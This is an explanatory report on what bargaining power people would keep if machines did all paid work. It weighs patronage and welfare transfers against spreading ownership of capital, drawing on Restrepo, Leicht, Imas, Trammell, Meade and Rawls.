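# Patronage and ownership as sources of human bargaining power in an automated economy

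## What people bargain with when their work is no longer needed

Most adults live by selling their work. That work also gives them bargaining power with employers, who lose output when staff walk out, and with governments, which lose tax revenue when wages stop. If machines did nearly all paid work, people would need another source of income and another reason for the rich and powerful to take notice of them.

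Patronage and ownership are the two main candidates to replace labor as a source of bargaining power. Patronage is support that the giver chooses to provide, usually in return for loyalty, service or prestige, and can withdraw. The patron may be a rich individual, a customer who wants a human to do the job, or the state. Ownership is a legal claim to an asset and its income that the holder can enforce against others, including the state. Some writers expect patronage to last, so that people without jobs could still live well. Others want governments to spread ownership of the machines before wages disappear. A more pessimistic group thinks that both would eventually fail unless people kept some power that did not depend on anyone's goodwill.

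### A worker, an employer and a machine

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused. Suppose a woman packs orders in a warehouse. Her work brings the firm $200 a day, and her best alternative job pays $100. Any wage between $100 and $200 leaves both sides better off than no deal. At a wage of $150, each would lose $50 a day if the talks failed, because the firm would lose the $50 it makes on her work and she would have to take the $100 job.

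How long each side can bear the loss matters as much as the size of the loss. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a master manufacturer could generally live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workmen could not last a week without employment. Smith acknowledged that the master might need the workman as much as the workman needed him in the long run, but "the necessity is not so immediate".

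If a machine can do the packing for $120 a day, the firm will no longer pay her more than that, however much the packing is worth. The gap between the least she will accept and the most the firm will pay shrinks from $100 to $20. If the machine's cost falls to $60, no wage suits both sides. The firm then loses nothing if she refuses to work, and it no longer has the long-run need for workers that Smith described. Her $100 job may disappear as well, since other employers can buy the same machine.

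The option to automate a job can weaken a worker's bargaining power even if the firm never buys the machine. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) models a labour market in which searching is costly for both workers and employers, so each job has a range of possible wages and bargaining settles the figure. An employer who could automate the job has an alternative if talks fail, which holds wages down even while output per worker rises. The paper also estimates the effect on the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. (The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of property.) The US labour share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the model, it would have been about 59.5% at the end of 2018 if automation had stayed at its long-run average.

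That would make automation responsible for half of the fall, though the estimate depends on the model, and weaker unions and more outsourcing may also have contributed. In the model, the option to automate reduced workers' bargaining power but unexpectedly raised employment, because firms advertised more jobs when a machine could fill the post if the search failed.

### Full automation as a premise

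This process ends in full automation, when machines can do all economically useful work as well as people and more cheaply. This report assumes full automation for the sake of argument and does not predict it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. In October 2025, the best AI agent matched or beat the human professional's work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which it released with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

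The index covers only work that people can do at a computer. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require physical labour or dealing with other people, so even a perfect score would not mean full automation. People could keep physical jobs for a long time, because seeing, moving and handling objects come easily to them but can take enormous amounts of computing to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores the consequences. If the computing these tasks need stays high enough relative to the computing available, people keep some of the essential physical tasks, and wages remain a share of national income.

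Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. An employer will then never pay a person more than the computing for the same job would cost. Suppose 100 units of computing could replace the entire workforce. Labour then earns at most half of all income in an economy with 100 units of computing, and at most 1% once the economy has 9,900. Labour's share can shrink this way without anyone's wage falling, because the computers' output grows while the workers' contribution stays the same.

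Restrepo argues that total wages would end up at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. A competitive economy that made the best use of everyone could not pay them less than they would earn there. The argument fails if the zone has to compete with the machine economy for land or other scarce resources. Some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, might also stay with people because the computing power needed to do them would be worth more elsewhere. Workers could still lose bargaining power without losing income. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped now, but that in the world of his model "we would not be missed". A waiter in that world might earn more than a waiter does today and still gain nothing by threatening to strike.

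Workers could also lose their bargaining power suddenly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which wages stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop steeply once automation passes a threshold. This can happen before machines can do every task. Wages could therefore stay healthy until shortly before workers lost their bargaining power.

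### What people can withhold

Ordinary people can bargain with their labour, taxes, votes, spending, property and, as a last resort, force. When their work is no longer needed, labour is the first of these they lose. *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, a 2025 essay in TIME, calls labour most people's "primary bargaining chip" and warns that companies would no longer need people to make a profit and governments would no longer need them for revenue.

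When people lose their wages, governments lose the taxes on those wages. Labour taxes, including social contributions, brought in 51.4% of all EU tax revenue, according to a European Commission report that the news service Agence Europe covered in *Fact that Member States' taxes are mainly levied on labour*. The EU's total tax revenue rose to 39.4% of GDP in 2024, and the European Commission (2026) attributed the rise largely to labour taxes. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that even modest job losses from AI could strain public finances just when people most need support.

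The think tank ITIF (2026) doubts that US revenue is in danger. It calculates that the labour share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall below the previous year's level, whereas the average decline over the past 73 years has been 0.1% a year. That is a reasonable answer about the near future, but under full automation the labour share falls much further. Even if revenue held up, most people could lose the power to withhold it. A state that taxed a few owners of machines could be rich, and it would lose nothing if everyone else refused to pay.

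When wages fall, workers' spending power falls too, unless other income replaces them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why firms would not prevent this themselves. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales (a tenth, if there are ten equal firms), because its former workers also bought from other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for the firms as a group. If wages sink close to the cost of the AI, people who still have jobs can buy little more than people who do not. Cash from a patron or the state would restore the spending, and recipients could still boycott one shop in favour of another. But their spending would give them little leverage over the giver, who could stop the payments.

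Automation also directly weakens the bargaining power people get from force. A government that relies on soldiers and police has to keep them willing to obey. Restrepo lists national security and policing among the kinds of work a growing economy cannot do without, and in his model computers eventually take over all such work, which would leave a ruler with far fewer people to persuade.

In law, at least, people don't need a job to vote or own property. Automation does not directly affect the right to vote, but some theorists hold that ordinary people won that right through the threat of revolt, and on that view they could lose it if the threat weakens. Property owners gain as labour's share of income falls, because capital's share rises, but people who have no savings when wages disappear do not share in that gain.

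Having something to withhold is not enough to give a person bargaining power. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) starts with a government that has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps by raising a tax. She can put up with it, which is worth 0 to her. She can protest, at a cost c. Or she can withdraw, which is worth E to her, for example by moving her money, stopping work, voting for someone else or leaving the country. The government values her continued support and investment at L.

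Work backwards from the end. If the government ignores her protest and she withdraws, it keeps the 1 and loses L. If it gives way, it hands back the 1 and keeps L. So it gives way only when L is greater than 1 and E is greater than 0, meaning that it needs her more than it needs what it took, and that she really would be better off withdrawing than submitting. If her threat is empty, the government ignores her and keeps both. (She also has to find protest worth the trouble, which requires that 1 − c be at least as large as E. A rich dissident with a pleasant house abroad may simply go.)

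Automation lowers L for people whose work the government valued, and it lowers E for people who could have left for another job. The model also implies that citizens' silence in history is hard to interpret, because a government ignores people who cannot withdraw whether or not it depends on them. Quiet citizens may therefore matter to it a great deal. Most observers thought the East German regime was stable and fairly independent of its people until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989.

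### From gifts to property

Patronage and ownership are the ends of a scale, and most proposals for a world without wages lie between them. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank five arrangements by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce the income. One is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone. Another is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that may pay dividends to citizens or finance public services. A third is universal basic capital, which gives everyone income-producing assets, such as shares, in their own name.

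| Arrangement | Who controls the income | Who controls the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors decide what to give; recipients spend what they get | Donors |
| Universal basic income | The government sets the payment; each person spends it | Private owners, under laws and taxes that elected politicians make |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which can pay it out or spend it on services | The state, as shareholder |
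| Universal basic capital | Each person, who receives the dividends directly | Each person, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital with a physical off switch | Each person | Each person, in law and in practice |

Trammell and Ho include philanthropy mainly to mark the end of the scale, and know of nobody who proposes relying on it. With a basic income, citizens influence the machines only by electing people who tax and regulate the firms that do business in their country. A wealth fund offers a stronger position, because the state keeps its dividends and shareholder votes even if a firm moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. With basic capital, citizens own their stakes directly, though the government might restrict sales so that nobody could sell their whole stake. The off switch would let owners shut down equipment, much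 as strikers withdraw their labour.

The ranking is based on control rather than money. Trammell and Ho set aside how much tax the state raises, and a generous basic income could easily be worth more than a small packet of shares. They also concede that there are several kinds of control. A democratic wealth fund that used its large block of votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate shareholders would have, and some shares carry no votes. People can also move along the scale themselves by buying shares with their basic income.

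A basic income is the hardest case to classify as patronage or ownership. Unlike a patron's allowance, it is owed to everyone by law, so an official cannot favour some recipients or cut off a troublesome one. But a legislature can cut it for everybody at once, and the recipients hold no asset to fall back on.

### Three questions to ask of any arrangement

Names such as "dividend" or "citizen's income" are a poor guide to how secure an arrangement is. Three questions get further.

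- Who can end it? A donor can stop on a whim. A legislature needs a majority, and a constitution may demand more than that. Shares continue until the holder sells them, the company fails or the state takes them.
- What can the recipient withhold in return? The warehouse packer could withhold $200 worth of work a day. A patron's client can withhold loyalty or prestige, which is worth something only to a patron who cares about them. Someone on a basic income can vote against the government that cuts it. In each case the answer has to include whether the other side would miss the thing, as the model of Clark, Golder and Golder requires.
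- Who enforces the claim? Nobody enforces a gift that has not yet arrived. Courts can enforce a benefit for as long as the statute stands, and they can enforce title to a share against a company or a thief. Enforcing it against the state is harder, because the state also supplies the police. An off switch would need no court, but it would work only until someone disabled it.

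## The case that support from others will last

Governments in every rich country pay pensions to retired people, even though retired people have no work to withhold. People who expect patronage to last cite facts like this one. They think voters and governments tend to look after those who cannot earn once there is enough money to do it, and that full automation would provide far more money.

### A century of growing support

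Mechanize, which makes AI training environments and wants every job automated, has published a bold version of the argument. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They still expect most people to become much richer, because people can also live on investments, rent and government payments.

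Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is the growth of public spending on pensions, disability support, family benefits, unemployment insurance, housing and healthcare. In developed countries, this spending rose from a single-digit percentage of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now. As countries grew richer, governments spent more on people who find work hardest and whose work is least useful to others. The decline of child labour is further evidence. Farming families once put children as young as five to work. When machines made families richer, parents sent their children to school instead, and governments outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues suggest that future laws might treat adult work as unnecessary too, or even inhumane.

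Barnett and colleagues doubt that the rich could block redistribution. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. They add that the rich would have abolished redistribution long ago if they could, yet welfare programmes are typically the largest items in government budgets.

This evidence is also compatible with the view that support depended on ordinary people's bargaining power. While welfare spending was growing, employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Wealth and bargaining power rose together, so the trend alone cannot show which of them produced the spending. Pensioners and children are not clean tests of whether support lasts without bargaining power. Most pensioners worked for decades, and the workers who now support them expect to grow old, while children mostly depend on parents who love them.

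Defenders of lasting support can argue that under full automation nearly every voter would depend on these payments. Pensioners get generous treatment even though they are a minority of voters. A party that proposed to cut off everyone who owned no machines would be asking most voters to make themselves destitute. This argument holds as long as elections decide what governments do.

In *AI & Jobs*, a sceptical essay on full automation, Anton Leicht concedes that the steady growth of welfare is hard to argue with. He notes that it continued even as armies became smaller and more technical, which should have made the threat of revolt less frightening. But he finds no convincing structural reason for the trend to continue once people have lost their leverage.

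### What support would cost

Growth reduces the share of output needed to fund a fixed level of support. Suppose an economy produces $80,000 per head today, and full automation raises that tenfold, to $800,000. If the government then pays every person $40,000, half of today's output per head, the payments cost 5% of output. If output per head only doubled, the same payments would cost 25%. In general, a payment worth a fraction *b* of today's output per head costs *b*/*g* of total output once output per head has grown *g* times.

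If output rose tenfold, which Barnett and colleagues regard as very conservative, a government that spent 15% of it on support, the low end of what developed countries spend now, could pay everyone $120,000 a year. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they calculate, the government could close Social Security's funding gaps, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year. They compare future humans to the citizens of Qatar, who live well while migrants do about 94% of the work, but the comparison holds only if people keep control of the state, as Qatar's citizens have.

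Leicht doubts that falling production costs would make today's way of life cheap to buy. Companies improve their products and stop selling the old versions, and anything that still takes human time tends to get more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. He writes that the life of a coal miner in 1900 might cost very little today, but nobody can buy it. He also suspects that owners short of computing power would find more profitable uses for it than making things for people with little money.

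A related difficulty is that someone living on $40,000 in an economy that produces $800,000 per head has a twentieth of the average income. Machines could make plenty of food, clothes and medicine for that person, but they could not make more land near the centre of a city, and the owners of the machines would outbid everyone else for it. Still, the payment could be much larger, since doubling it would bring its cost only to 10% of output.

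However, a low cost does not guarantee that support will continue. Leicht's example is the United States' cuts to USAID, its foreign aid agency. The richest country in history stopped paying for help that cost it little and that, by many reports, did a great deal of good. The example is weaker evidence about how people would treat their fellow citizens, because those who lost American aid could not vote in American elections.

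### Why owners might keep paying

Support could last even if the people paying for it felt no generosity. Trammell and Ho point out that if one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They keep paying because the courts would make them pay too if they stopped.

Suppose 100 owners of machines each owe $10 million a year, of which $6 million goes to people without jobs and $4 million goes to courts, police and tax inspectors. An owner who cheats saves $10 million but has to pay a $30 million fine, because the other 99 are still funding the inspectors. Each owner is therefore better off paying as long as he expects the others to keep paying.

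Trammell and Ho use this mechanism to show that permanent transfers to people who produce nothing are possible, not that they are likely. They note that, by the same logic, owners could sustain an annual gift without any government policy if each made the gift a condition of cooperating with the others. A shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset that arrangement. The tax has a similar weakness, because the 100 owners could agree to replace it with a tax of $4 million, enforce it with the same inspectors and fines, and save $6 million each. The recipients would have no say in that agreement unless their votes count.

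The owners might want to pay because they need customers. In the previous section's model of AI layoffs, each firm cut jobs without counting the sales that other firms would lose. A tax on all the firms could restore the lost spending. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, a discussion paper for the labour economics institute IZA, Saint-Paul (2025) works out which owners would support such a tax.

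In his model, AI has replaced all skilled workers, so everyone earns the same basic wage. People buy necessities first, then less essential goods in a set order until their money runs out. Suppose the wage is $10 a day and each good costs $1 to buy and 50 cents to make. Workers buy the first ten goods on the list. The owner who makes the eighth good already sells it to everyone and wants no tax, but the owner who makes the twelfth sells nothing to workers. He would like a one-third tax on profits, which would give each worker another $2 a day, just enough to buy the eleventh good and his.

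That tax would be good for him but bad for the owners as a group. They would sell twelve goods instead of ten, and their profits before tax would rise from $5 to $6 per worker, but they would pay $2 of that in tax and keep $4.

The result therefore depends on how the owners settle their differences. If the maker of a less essential good decides, and the state can collect the tax, workers get a basic income. If policy goes to the highest bidder, the makers of necessities win, and Saint-Paul finds that redistribution falls to zero. Owners can also restrict AI to preserve a middle class of skilled workers. Makers of necessities will pay for such restrictions if they expect popular pressure to force high taxes on them once AI arrives.

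Workers in this model still earn a basic wage, but under full automation they would have nothing to spend except what the owners gave them. The owners as a group could never get back more than they had handed out. Leicht therefore thinks that spending financed by transfers gives people no leverage. A government could stop the payments, leave the money with the owners and see roughly the same total spending. He accepts that money may circulate at different speeds depending on who holds it, but thinks interest rates and taxes could correct for that more easily than transfers could. The maker of the twelfth good would object to ending the payments, since his competitors would have been paying much of the tax that bought his product. Recipients would then have some allies among the owners, but they still couldn't threaten the owners themselves.

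### Whether the habit of giving would survive

Leicht expects laws, habits and decent feelings to keep support going for some time after people lose their leverage, but he expects that support to wear away slowly. His forecast falls between two views that he rejects. The "thin veneer" view holds that democracy, welfare and charity exist only because ordinary people can strike, stop buying or revolt, so support ends once they can't. The "deep utopia" view, which he attributes to Mechanize, holds that people want to share and will do so whenever there is enough to go around.

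Leicht expects this because he thinks the decent feelings come from shared circumstances. Most people today work or look for work, run similar risks of losing a job or falling ill, and can imagine themselves in a claimant's position, so many still see welfare as insurance they might need. Under full automation, a small group would own the machines and make the decisions, with no reason to fear unemployment. Leicht thinks they might feel compassion for everyone else, but less respect and kinship. He expects that they would eventually resent how the recipients spent their time, or find something they would rather do with the money.

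Such a decline would be hard to reverse. Today, when a government treats people badly, they can vote it out, strike or protest. Leicht thinks votes could also come to matter less, for the same reasons that welfare would. By the time the cuts proved the optimists wrong, the recipients would be unable to force anyone to restore what they had lost.

There is little evidence on how quickly fellow-feeling fades in people who have never worked, and the USAID cuts don't add to it, because Americans never shared a working life with most of the recipients. A supporter of Mechanize's view could also say that people care about others for many reasons besides shared work, such as family, nationality or religion. But people who trust in support that later disappears may have no remedy, while preparing for a decline that never comes wastes some effort. Leicht therefore argues that even people who lean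 towards the optimistic view should act as if his were correct.

He wants governments to keep automation from advancing faster than institutions can cope with. They could encourage technology that makes workers more productive and keep people in roles where they add value. He opposes a general halt to AI research, which he considers politically unworkable, and he doubts that full automation is close. He thinks a good long-term settlement would have to be durable and somewhat global, and let most people keep making valuable contributions. He knows of no proposal that gets any of this right.

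### Alex Imas and the relational sector

Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, believes that people will still have something valuable to contribute. Google DeepMind made him its "Director of AGI Economics", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026). In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts the growth of a relational sector of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. He counts nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, waiters, tailors and live performers among its workers.

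Imas starts from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more. Machines made food cheap, and people could only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Economists call this movement of spending and jobs between sectors structural change. One study he relies on attributes over 75% of it to income effects, meaning that people want different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, he expects spending to move to whatever people want more of as they get richer.

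He takes household budgets as a sign that this will be human attention. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

Imas also thinks that this demand is hard to satisfy, because people want things that others want and cannot have. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this by asking people the most they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some participants at random from buying one, the rest offered nearly 50% more. In another experiment, 100 people stated what they would pay for an art print if all of them could buy it and if only 60 of them could. The median offer was 50% higher in the second case.

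In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints described as human-made or as involving AI. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For AI-generated prints, the difference was 21%. Imas's explanation is that people feel a machine could always make another of anything it has made. Exclusivity can also come from things that nobody makes any more, so a billionaire who wants what others cannot have could buy a private beach or a Roman statue.

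A small taste for human company could in theory dominate the whole economy. Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, illustrates this before arguing against it. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and humans only 1, so the taste for human services is mild. But the value of one more machine-made good falls quickly as such goods pile up, while the number of people stays the same. Fix *L* at 1 and let prices follow the value of one more unit. People then spend about 9% of their money on human services when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

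Trammell doubts that it will happen, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their money on singers. The prediction would have failed because people later invented cars, smartphones and other things to buy. Human services also take time to enjoy, and someone who spends an evening listening to a human musician gives up machine-made entertainment that might be far better. If it is, people would turn down even a free ticket to hear the musician. The very rich may also come to compete over who owns the most productive capital, which requires no human labour once machines can build machines. Trammell concludes that the taste for human services will probably slow the fall in the labour share without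 reversing it.

Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, though he says that the labour share may well shrink and that much of the income may go to land, energy and computing power. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

The two economists mostly disagree about what counts as human service. Trammell is thinking of performers, and notes that wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US GDP. Imas also includes care, education and hospitality, and says these fields employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of those people have jobs because no machine can yet change a dressing or calm a class of seven-year-olds. Nobody knows how many patients would still pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were just as gentle and never tired.

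### What buyers pay for a human

People say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated art, reviews a long series of experiments in which participants liked the same paintings less when researchers labelled them as AI-made. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human.

People favor human work less consistently when they have to pay for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the beginning of a short story, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was AI-written rated it lower but were willing to pay as much as the others to finish it.

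Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested Imas's prediction more directly. Participants designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others by itself. Other participants then stated the most they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a basic version. In the first of three studies, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of professional designers.

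The researchers told some buyers who had designed each game and did not tell the others. Across the studies, buyers who did not know paid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew paid 6.0 cents more. The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Also telling buyers that the money would go to the human designer made no difference.

This counts against the idea that a "human-made" label will sell ordinary digital goods, but it is a weaker test of the relational sector as a whole. All the human designers worked with an AI, and according to Imas, any AI involvement makes a product feel less exclusive. The buyers also never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between them might have changed the result. Parents choosing a childminder pay for someone they know and trust. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* also points out that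 live music has survived 130 years of recordings, and audiences still go to see musicians who are far from the top of the profession.

### A trade or a favour

If Imas is right, some workers keep real bargaining power. A diner who wants a human waiter loses something if the waiter stays at home, and no machine can make up for it. By contrast, the waiter in Restrepo's model, from the previous section, had a job only because computers were more useful elsewhere, so nobody would have missed him. Leicht agrees that jobs resting on a genuine preference for humans would give people leverage, unlike jobs that exist as disguised welfare.

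The waiter's leverage depends on who else wants the job. Suppose a rich diner would pay $50 extra for human service. If only one person in town can provide it, she can ask for nearly all of the $50. If a hundred people without other work would do it for $10, she will get about $10, because the diner can replace her with another human. In an automated economy, machines would have pushed millions of people towards this kind of work, and the machines' owners would have a large share of the money to pay for it. Workers could improve their terms by forming a union or by having another income to live on while they refused bad offers.

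The customer may not pay the worker directly. Imas opens his essay with Starbucks, which cut back on automation and hired more baristas after finding that small touches of hospitality kept customers in its cafes. Starbucks employs the baristas and decides how much of the extra revenue they receive. Imas acknowledges that relational workers may still be selling their labour to capital.

Work that only people can provide becomes more like patronage as the number of possible buyers falls. A nurse can stop working for a rude patient if thousands of others would hire her. A personal chef who lives in a billionaire's house may lose both his income and his home if he offends his employer, so he has to be deferential as well as cook. The nobles who waited on Louis XIV at Versailles also provided something only people could provide, but they served a single patron.

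Leverage over customers would not automatically give workers leverage over a government. A strike by nurses would do harm if patients refused to accept machines, and a strike by tailors and personal trainers would inconvenience the rich for a while, but in both cases the state could still fund itself by taxing the owners.

The taste for exclusivity could weaken support for everyone else. Imas and Madarász use it to explain why opposition to a higher minimum wage is strongest among people who earn just above the minimum, who would lose their lead over people who earn less. Rich people with the same taste would have a reason both to hire a human tailor and to oppose payments that let everyone else afford one.

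## The case for spreading ownership of the machines

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what would happen if automation made a country much richer but sent nearly all the output to a few property owners. The automated industries would need few workers. Wages elsewhere would fall, and people would take jobs doing what the very rich wanted done by hand. Society would return to "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". Rich people who hire human tailors and oppose payments to everyone else would fit easily into this society, which Meade called the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and thought hideous.

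He contrasted it with an automated society in which everyone owned a similar amount of property. People would still act, dance, paint and play sport for one another, but their customers would have about the same income and status as they did, so they would no longer be "the poor sycophants of immoderately rich patrons". An actor would do the same work in either society, but her dividends in this one would let her turn a part down.

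### Meade's arithmetic

Meade used a short formula to show how much depends on who owns the property. Let *q* be the labour share. If a group receives a fraction *p* of all income from property and a fraction *l* of all earnings, its share of total income is

*i* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *l* *q*

In Britain in 1959, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received 66% of property income and 17% of earnings. Meade put labour's share of income at about 85%, so they received 24% of all income. If automation cut labour's share to 75%, they would receive 29%. The same calculation applies to lower labour shares, and to a country where everyone owns the same amount of property, so that the top 5% receive only 5% of property income.

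| Labour share | Top 5%'s share of income, property as in 1959 | Top 5%'s share of income, property spread equally |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 24% | 15% |
| 75% | 29% | 14% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% |
| 5% | 64% | 6% |

Automation makes incomes less equal when a few people own most of the property, and more equal when everyone owns the same amount. Rearranging the formula as *i* = *l* + (*p* − *l*)(1 − *q*) shows why. As the labour share falls, a group gains if its share of property income is larger than its share of earnings, and loses if it is smaller.

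The 64% is probably too low, because some of the top 5% in 1959 had high salaries and little property. Once wages hardly matter, the people with the most property will have the highest incomes. The wealthiest 5% of Britons received 92% of property income. If that pattern held at a labour share of 5%, they would receive about 88% of all income.

### Four remedies

Meade considered four ways to prevent the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise. One was for unions or the law to force wages up. He expected this to create a small class of workers with protected jobs, or mass unemployment, unless society rationed work by limiting hours and keeping some people out of jobs. Under full automation, even rationing would fail, because employers facing high wages would buy machines instead.

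The government could also tax rich people's incomes and pay benefits to the poor, a system Meade called the welfare state. He preferred this to high minimum wages, because employers could pay whatever wage kept people in work and benefits would make up the difference. But he thought really equal incomes would require very steep taxes, which would discourage people from working, saving and taking risks.

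His other objection was about power. A man with property can "snap his fingers" at those who pay him, because he can live on his capital for a time, while a man without any must keep pleasing an employer or qualifying for money from a public authority. Full automation would weaken the objection about incentives, since the economy would no longer need people to work hard, but strengthen this one, because the public authority might be the only payer left.

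A government can take away a benefit that people must qualify for. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and began to draw a pension in 1955. The government deported him the next year because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and then stopped his pension. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that he had no property right to it. If he had owned shares instead, the US Constitution would have required the government to compensate him for taking them.

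Meade's third remedy was a property-owning democracy, an economy with private property in which policy keeps ownership widely spread. He wanted a tax on gifts and inheritances that rose with the total each recipient had received over a lifetime. A millionaire who left everything to one rich nephew would lose most of it to the state, but could avoid the tax by leaving modest sums to many people who had inherited little. Meade also proposed an annual tax on wealth, investment trusts for small savers, and schemes to help tenants buy their council houses. (His programme included a eugenic proposal to reduce births among low earners, which the case for spreading property does not need.)

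The fourth was a socialist state that owned the property and paid every citizen an equal dividend. This could give people the same income as equal private holdings. But Meade thought owning property also gave people security and independence, so he recommended a mixture of state and private ownership. He admitted he could not say what the best mixture was.

He also warned that a state can own less than it appears to. Public bodies managed about 42% of Britain's property, but the national debt was larger than the value of that property, so the state's net wealth was negative. A government that borrowed to fill a wealth fund would similarly gain an asset and a debt of equal size.

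### Property and independence

The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed the term "property-owning democracy" from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he compared it with what he called welfare-state capitalism, where a small class owns most of the productive assets and the government tops up the incomes of people who do badly. A property-owning democracy spreads assets and skills in advance, so fewer people need help later.

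Rawls objected that under welfare-state capitalism, people who control the economy can also control politics, even if everyone has a vote. He also objected that people who depend on benefits for years may feel left out and stop taking part in public life. A generous basic income would not fully answer either objection, because neither is about how much money the poor receive.

Rawls wanted society to spread education and training as well as property. Under full automation, skills would no longer earn anything, so only property such as shares, land and machines would be left to distribute. His argument does not require this property to be privately owned, since he thought democratic socialism could also be just, provided that a small group did not control the economy.

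James Harrington, a republican thinker in seventeenth-century England, made a related argument. He held that political power follows the ownership of land, and that a man who "cannot live upon his own must be a servant". Modern thinkers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, say that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with him at will, even if that never happens. On this view, even a footman with a kind employer is unfree, and he still has to watch the employer's mood.

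Politicians have also used this argument to deny poor people the vote. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that people without property would vote as others told them to. If most people came to live on payments from the state or the rich, someone could revive that argument.

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed a tax on inheritances that would pay everyone £15 at the age of 21, as compensation for the loss of their natural share in the land. He thought a young couple could use the money to buy a cow and some tools and start farming. That plan depended on their labour. A person whose labour is worth nothing needs enough property to live on the income from it, which is far more than the money needed to start a farm.

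### How property concentrates

Meade also worked out how fast a person's property grows. If she has earnings *E* and property *K*, receives a rate of return *V* and saves a fraction *S* of her income, her property grows each year at the rate

*k* = *S*(*E* + *VK*)/*K* = *SE*/*K* + *SV*

The earnings term, *SE*/*K*, helps people who own little. Suppose a nurse earns $40,000, owns $10,000 of shares that return 3%, and saves 5% of her income. Her property grows by about 20% a year. An heir with $100 million, a 6% return and no job saves half his income, so his property grows by 3% a year and the nurse is catching up, though she starts far behind.

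Without her wage, her property grows by only 0.15% a year. After a century at these rates, her $10,000 would become about $11,600, and his $100 million would become about $1.9 billion. A basic income could partly replace wages as a way to build property, but only if it left people with something to save.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because rich people save more and get higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is not much use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this check on inequality.

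Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or with their heirs, unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war intervenes. Within that group, the most patient savers would pull ahead. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, so rich parents would have good reason to put their money in trusts that their children could not empty. The argument also applies to countries. Poor countries have been catching up by combining underused workers with imported machines, and they would lose that advantage.

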